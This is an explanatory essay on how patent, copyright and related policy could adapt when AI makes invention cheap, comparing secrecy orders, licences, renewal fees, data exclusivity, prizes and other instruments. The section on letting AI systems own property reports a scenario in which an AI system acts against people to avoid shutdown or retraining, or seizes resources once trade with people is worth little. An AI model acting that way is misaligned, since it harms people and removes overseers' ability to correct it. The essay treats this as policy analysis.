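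Some discoveries are also dangerous to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK in detail in July, but that attack did not affect any system in use.

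The public could benefit from the December findings without learning the methods. Governments and companies can protect themselves by switching to newer standards based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. Publishing the attacks before then could have helped criminals more than defenders.

However, keeping the methods secret only delays their discovery by others. The statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs", and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If four other laboratories would each take two years on average to find the same weakness, with an equal chance of success every day, the first would find it after about six months on average.

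Patents played no part in this case, since patent law generally excludes mathematical results. But an inventor who wants a patent on a new explosive has to describe how to make it. The United States can keep such descriptions from being published by issuing secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Defense agencies can inspect patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the patent office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and doesn't grant the patent while the order lasts. Each order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. The applicant can ask for compensation, but anyone who breaks the order may lose the right to a patent and go to prison.

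Secrecy orders apply only to inventions in patent applications. An AI developer that never files avoids government review for these orders, so they would miss many of the most important AI methods. If shorter patents led more inventors to choose trade secrets, the government would see fewer dangerous inventions before someone used or sold them. Reviewers might overlook a dangerous invention if AI instead led to far more applications.

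Excessive secrecy also does harm, because other inventors can't build on what they never see. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that secrecy can severely limit the spread of inventions, citing Daniel Gross's study of American secrecy orders in World War II. For a dangerous discovery, a confidential report to the government, like the one Anthropic and OpenAI made, is more useful than a patent application, provided the discoverer chooses to make the report.

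### Licenses that limit how people use an invention

A patent owner can allow some uses of an invention and forbid others. In 2016, the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center in Massachusetts, licensed its patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto for work on crops. The license ruled out gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and seeds that grow into sterile plants. It also restricted work on tobacco. If a company uses a patented method in a way its license doesn't permit, the owner can sue it for infringement.

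The Broad could set these conditions because it controlled important patents on a method that was hard to replace. No one has that kind of control over AI. Many basic AI methods have been public for years, so no one can patent them now, and developers can often choose another method if a license is too strict. A patent owner also can't easily see which methods a competitor uses inside its own data center, or sue over use in a country where the owner has no patent.

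A patent owner who proves infringement may still be unable to stop it. Truth on the Market explains that American courts presumed the owner should get an order to stop the infringer, until the Supreme Court ended that presumption in 2006. A court may now award money and let the infringement continue, which does little for an owner who wants to prevent a dangerous use. The post calls on Congress to restore the presumption. That would make safety conditions easier to enforce, but it would also help owners who only want a higher price.

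Conditions in a patent license also lapse when the patent expires, so shorter patent terms would end them sooner. The conditions could still influence a large company that wants to stay within the law, but they would have almost no effect on a criminal or on a government that has decided to ignore the patent.

In *Reorienting patent policy towards responsible AI design*, Vertinsky (2025) argues that scholars have paid too much attention to whether machine-made inventions qualify for patents. She also argues that policymakers, influenced by the largest technology companies, have focused too much on strengthening private incentives. She proposes that the debate turn to how patents can encourage responsible design.

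Patent offices could encourage work on AI safety by examining applications on safety tools first, much as the US patent office has sped up applications on green technology. This would cost little, but it would matter little to developers that file only a handful of applications a year. A longer patent for safety inventions would offer developers more money, but it could easily do harm. If a company found a reliable way to detect when a model was deceiving its users, the public would want every developer to use it immediately, but a longer patent would give the company more time to charge competitors for the method or keep it from them.

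### Letting AI systems own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their aim is to prevent conflict between people and AI systems, not to encourage invention. People can shut down or retrain an AI system, so a system with goals of its own might have reason to act against them first. People who expect this have reason to act first too. Salib and Goldstein argue that if the two sides could trade, each would have something to lose from conflict.

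Suppose an AI system could gain 5 by seizing resources once, but doing so would end all trade. If trade brings it 1 a year and it discounts the future at 10% a year, trade is worth about 10 today, so it gains more by continuing to trade. If people have so little to offer that trade brings it only 0.3 a year, trade is worth about 3, and it gains more by seizing the resources. Property rights might therefore stop protecting people once AI systems no longer gained much from trading with them.

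Owning property could also make an AI system harder to defeat in a conflict. With money, it could buy computing power, run more copies of itself and pay people to act for it, all of which would increase what it could gain by attacking. Governments could limit how much it owned, but a strict limit would also leave it with less to lose by attacking.

The law would also have to decide who the owner was. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once and retrain it a month later. The copies could count as one owner or thousands, and the retrained model might or might not inherit their property. If the developer could train a system to sign over whatever it earned, the system's rights would in effect belong to the developer. An AI system also might not care about owning things, and then the threat of losing them wouldn't influence it.

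The property doesn't have to include patents, because under Salib and Goldstein's reasoning the AI system needs only something of value that it could lose, such as wages in a bank account. Abbott's proposal, described earlier, would name the system as the inventor but give the patent to the system's owner. If the system owned the patents on its inventions instead, buyers would pay monopoly prices to an inventor that may not need the incentive, and the system could decide who could use them.

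## Designs other than one shorter term for everything

A World Trade Organization member that cut all its patents to five years would break TRIPS, a trade agreement that requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing. TRIPS also forbids members to discriminate between fields of technology. Other members can challenge a country that breaks these rules and may win the right to impose trade penalties on it.

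Copyright leaves even less room, because the Berne Convention's minimum for most works is the author's life plus 50 years. The United States and the European Union could charge a fee for the 20 years they add to that minimum. This would put many forgotten works in the public domain sooner but would hardly change the incentive to write new ones.

Governments can still change what it costs to keep a patent, whom the patent binds and who pays for development. They can also create rights that aren't patents.

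### Terms set by industry or by investment

The White House science office, OSTP (2025), asked the public which regulatory changes would promote AI innovation and adoption. Thomas Krause, a former solicitor of the US patent office, replied in October 2025 that patent policy was the biggest federal obstacle. According to Ritti (2025), in *Ex-USPTO solicitor tells White House AI, US patent law, a 'regulatory mismatch'*, Krause wants patent terms "tied to actual investment needs and innovation cycles" and considers two decades of exclusivity "indefensible" in the AI era. That is a fair description of a 20-year patent on the software in the earlier example, which needs about three years of protection once AI makes ideas cheap to produce, but the drug still needs about 18 years.

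The simplest way to separate the two is to set a term for each industry. Companies would then describe their inventions in whatever way got them the longest term, so a program that reads heart scans might be labeled a medical device. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also expect lobbying, because the companies seeking special treatment have far more at stake than anyone defending the public. AI would quickly make industry terms outdated. In the earlier example, the drug's patent term could fall from 18 years to nine if AI halved the cost and length of development.

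A term based on investment would depend on each product's costs. The company would submit audited accounts, and the government would set a term long enough to repay the costs. Failed projects make this difficult. The drug company spent its 400 on ten candidates at 40 each, and only one worked. If auditors counted only that candidate and the 10 spent on invention, one year of sales at 50 would repay the counted costs, and the company would lose the other 360. But if auditors also counted failures, companies would have a reason to charge unrelated failures to a successful drug.

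The rule could also reward waste. If every 40 of spending earned another year of protection worth 50, the company would make 10 by running an unnecessary trial. To prevent that, the rule would have to provide less than a dollar of extra profit for each extra dollar spent, and a guaranteed minimum term would make up the difference. A company that owned its AI system could still inflate its costs by charging itself a high price to use the system.

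Both versions conflict with TRIPS if they shorten ordinary patents. A government could instead use either version to set the length of a separate right, or to decide which products deserve more than 20 years.

### A separate, weaker right for AI-made inventions

Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation*, proposes a weaker right than a patent for inventions that no person made, similar to the utility models that Germany, Japan and China offer for simpler inventions. The patent office would register these inventions without checking whether they were new or obvious, and protection would last ten years or less, perhaps longer for a vaccine than for an antenna. An owner who sued would have to prove that the invention qualified. Fewer than 2% of American patents ever led to a lawsuit, so courts would need to examine only a small share of the inventions. Dornis also considers limiting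 owners to damages, so they could collect money from an infringer but not block its product.

Some versions of the idea also cover creative works. Ukraine created a separate 25-year right for AI output in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fusion of AI and Human Talent Puts IP Protection at a Crossroad*. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC favors shorter terms and more openness about training data.

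The main objection is that applicants would relabel their inventions. In 2000 the US patent office began giving applications for business methods, such as a new way of selling online, a second review. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite research by John Allison and Starling Hunter showing that applicants then wrote their applications to avoid that category. Applicants would have a much stronger reason to avoid a label that shortened their protection by years. The software earns 1 a year and goes on sale a year after filing, so it would earn 4 under a five-year right and 19 under an ordinary patent. Even if a company lost all protection when caught lying, lying would earn it more on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 79%.

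A separate right could also distort research. A company developing a vaccine might hire pharmacologists instead of using a cheaper AI system to get the better right. As AI's part in research grows, whether an invention counts as AI-made would matter in more cases, so companies would have more reason to dispute it.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest a voluntary version that would reduce the incentive to lie. A company could ask the patent office to certify that its AI system reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. It could then get quick protection for each invention without separate examination, in return for a shorter term or a duty to license on fair terms. Companies would probably choose this route for products that quickly become obsolete. They would still seek full patents on inventions that were cheap to develop and have long-lasting profits, so the largest windfalls would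 remain.

TRIPS might allow a separate right if it wasn't legally a patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that the European Union's special right for databases has so far survived challenges under the treaty. A country that offered only the weaker right would also have to defend refusing ordinary patents for AI-made inventions.

### Renewal fees that rise with time

Like investment-based terms, renewal fees avoid the relabeling problem because they don't depend on who or what made the invention. Many patent owners already must pay to keep their patents in force. In the United States, a large company pays three times over a patent's life, and the last payment is about $8,000. That is enough to make owners drop worthless patents, but far less than the $250,000 a year the water filter earns.

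If the fee instead started at $1,000 a year and doubled every year, the filter's owner would pay $128,000 in the eighth year and then give up the patent, because the ninth year would cost $256,000. Over eight years the owner would keep $1.745 million after fees. That would more than cover a filter that AI helped create for $380,000, but not one that cost $2 million. The owner would give up the patent at the same point in either case, because that decision depends on what the patent earns and not on what the invention cost.

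Steep fees would also take little from the most profitable inventions. The owner of a program that earned $100 million a year would keep the patent for 17 years and pay about 8% of the earnings in fees. The fees would work better against large collections of low-value patents, which AI makes cheap to build up. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest charging more as a company's collection grows, though a company could avoid the higher fees by splitting its patents among subsidiaries.

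American law limits the use of fees for this purpose. According to USPTO's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2024), the agency may set fees only to recover its total costs. Its power to set them was due to expire in September 2026, and Congress extended it only through December, according to Legis1's *Patent Office Faces December Deadline In Reform Debate* (2026). C4IP (2026), a group that favors strong patents, supports a long renewal but values the limit on total fees. Even with that power, changing a fee generally takes about two years, former agency head David Kappos says in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026).

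Existing patent fees could fail to cover the USPTO's costs if AI produces many short-lived inventions. The office recovers about half of its examination costs from renewal fees, so it loses money on a patent that the owner soon drops. Charging more at filing would fix this, but it would be harder on inventors who don't yet know whether anyone wants their product.

The Trump administration has considered a different kind of fee, an annual charge that reports described in Cleary Gottlieb's *US Secretary of Commerce Is Considering Overhaul of Patent Fee System* put at 1–5% of a patent's estimated value. If the filter's patent was worth $5 million at the start, a 5% charge would take all of the first year's profit. Owners would argue for low values, and Law360's *How Value-Based Patent Fees May Shape IP Strategies* expects disputes over the estimates. A competitor could later use an owner's low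 estimate against them in a lawsuit or licensing negotiation.

Renewal fees fit within TRIPS as long as owners can keep their patents for 20 years by paying. Fees so high that owners had no real option to pay would invite a challenge. The Berne Convention, which bars compulsory registration for foreign authors, also rules out similar fees on their works during the minimum copyright term.

### A defense for independent inventors

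Patent law could let people use what they invent independently, as copyright law does for independently created works. The United States already has a narrow defense for a company that was using an invention commercially at least a year before the patent owner filed. Dornis would widen this defense for AI-made inventions and might extend it to companies that came up with the invention after the filing date.

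The independent-invention defense would weaken patents most on inventions that many companies could find, so it would partly serve the same purpose as a stricter obviousness test. If a second company independently invented the water filter and each earned $60,000 a year, each would make $1.2 million over 20 years. That would cover the cost of the $380,000 filter but not the $2 million one. An invention that nobody else could find would keep its full protection.

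More capable AI would make independent invention more common but also easier to fake. A company could train a model on published patent applications, ask it to solve a problem that one of them already solves, and present the answer as its own discovery. Courts could require a dated record of the search and a model trained before the application was published, but a company could still use careful prompts to steer the model toward the published solution.

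For drugs, the defense would have to apply only to rivals that ran their own trials. TRIPS allows limited exceptions to patent rights, and a defense for companies already using the invention fits within that allowance more easily than one open to every later inventor.

### Exclusivity for trial data

Trial-data exclusivity protects a drug company's spending on clinical trials, which remains high even when ideas become inexpensive to generate. For a set time, the regulator won't rely on the original company's trials to approve a copy of the drug. The company doesn't need a human inventor or even a patentable molecule to qualify, so it would keep this protection even if someone flooded the field with AI-generated publications that made the molecule unpatentable.

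Data exclusivity starts when regulators approve the drug, so slow trials don't use it up. Ten years would be enough for the drug in the earlier example, however long its trials took, but the five years usual in the United States would not. TRIPS requires countries to protect certain trial data from unfair commercial use but sets no number of years, so governments could shorten the period if AI made trials cheaper. Some separate trade agreements set a minimum.

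Companies could abuse data exclusivity by running small trials on slightly altered drugs to get new periods of protection. Regulators would have to limit each new period to the altered version and let others copy the old one. Data exclusivity also doesn't protect software or other products that don't need a regulator's approval.

Without a patent, two companies might also run expensive trials on the same molecule at the same time. De Rassenfosse and colleagues imagine that AI has made every useful compound public, and suggest that governments could auction the exclusive right to test and sell each one, much as they auction radio frequencies. With the molecule already known, the drug would cost 400 to develop and earn 500 over ten years, so companies would bid up to 100. If AI halved the development cost, bids could rise to 300, and the extra 200 would go to the public treasury.

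Buyers would still pay monopoly prices for ten years. The government could instead give the exclusive right to whichever company asked for the shortest period. In this example, competition would push the period down to eight years, or four if development costs halved, without the government having to know those costs. A few bidders could agree to ask for longer periods. A company might also buy a right just to keep a competing drug off the market, so the contract would need deadlines for starting and finishing the trials.

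### Prizes and government purchase of patents

A prize pays an inventor without making buyers pay a monopoly price. If the government offered $400,000 for a working filter that anyone could copy, a company could develop it for $380,000 and households could buy it for $10 from the first day. The amount is hard to choose, because a prize based on the old $2 million cost would overpay the inventor and one set too low would attract nobody. The government also has to describe what it wants, and AI systems can search for designs that pass its tests but work badly in practice.

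The economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to price inventions that already exist. The purchase has four steps:

1. A patent owner offers a patent for sale, and the government invites other companies to submit sealed bids.
2. The companies study the invention and bid what they think its future profits are worth.
3. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's value, adds a fixed markup because inventions are usually worth more to the public than to their owners, and offers the owner that price.
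4. If the owner accepts, the government usually lets everyone use the invention. In a randomly chosen minority of cases, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead.

The random sales give companies a reason to bid carefully, since any of them might have to pay, but they don't stop an owner from asking a friend to overbid by $1 million. When the invention goes to the public, the government overpays and the two can share the money. When the friend has to buy the patent, the overpayment goes to the owner as part of the price. Basing the offer on the third-highest bid would force the owner to find more accomplices.

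Bids for the filter would be about $5 million. Paying that much would save buyers $7 million over 20 years, a net gain of $2 million. But taxes discourage some useful work and investment. If that cost were 30 cents for each dollar raised, it would reduce the net gain to $500,000. A large markup could cost more than the purchase saves unless it encouraged enough new inventions.

AI makes it more urgent to free useful inventions for others to build on, but a patent purchase can't remove the windfall. The owner of a filter that cost $380,000 to develop won't sell a patent worth $5 million for much less than $5 million. Freeing one invention also lowers the value of patents on similar products, so Kremer suggested handling close substitutes together, which would be harder if AI produced hundreds of them. Prizes and voluntary purchases fit within both treaties because owners can keep their rights.

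### Public funding

A government can also pay for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. This helps companies that can't afford to wait for a prize, but the government pays even if the research fails, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of persuasive proposals. Paying in stages, as each test succeeds, would reduce the money lost on failed projects.

Governments may end up funding discovery when they should fund testing. According to JD Supra's *AI Legal Watch* (2025), the White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. If AI makes promising molecules plentiful, money spent finding more of them will achieve less than money spent testing them. According to the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Bayh Dole Coalition Comments on OSTP RFI re Accelerating American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), federally funded research has helped launch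 more than 19,000 startups. Many of those companies still needed private money to develop a product, and investors often want exclusive rights in return. If the public also paid a drug's development costs, the case for a monopoly would be much weaker.

Neither TRIPS nor the Berne Convention limits this kind of spending. The main political obstacle is that taxpayers in one country would pay for trials that benefit patients everywhere. Countries could share the cost, but each would have a reason to let the others pay.

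### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | What it does best | Main way to game it | Effect of cheaper AI invention | Fit with the treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms by industry | Separates drugs from software | Describing a product as something else | Terms go out of date quickly | Patents under 20 years break TRIPS |
| Terms by investment | Matches protection to cost | Padding costs and wasting money | More useful as costs diverge | Same limit, unless it is a separate right |
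| Separate AI right | Gives cheap inventions less protection | Hiding AI's role | The label affects more inventions | Possible if it isn't a patent |
| Rising renewal fees | Clears away low-value patents | Splitting up patent collections | More useful against large collections | Fit TRIPS if affordable; Berne bars them for foreign works' minimum term |
| Independent-inventor defense | Weakens patents on easy inventions | Faking an independent discovery | More genuine claims and more false ones | A narrow version fits TRIPS |
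| Trial-data exclusivity | Pays for drug testing | Minor changes that restart protection | More useful while trials stay expensive | Fits TRIPS |
| Auctioned development rights | Reveal the profit or time a developer needs | Collusion, or buying rights to block a rival | More useful if molecules become public knowledge | Fit if no patent is taken away |
| Prizes | Avoid monopoly prices | Designing only to pass the test | Old cost estimates become too high | Fit if voluntary |
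| Patent purchase | Frees existing inventions | Inflated bids | Cheap inventions can still command high prices | Fits if voluntary |
| Public funding | Pays for work before it succeeds | Persuasive proposals for weak projects | Testing becomes a better use of the money | Fits |
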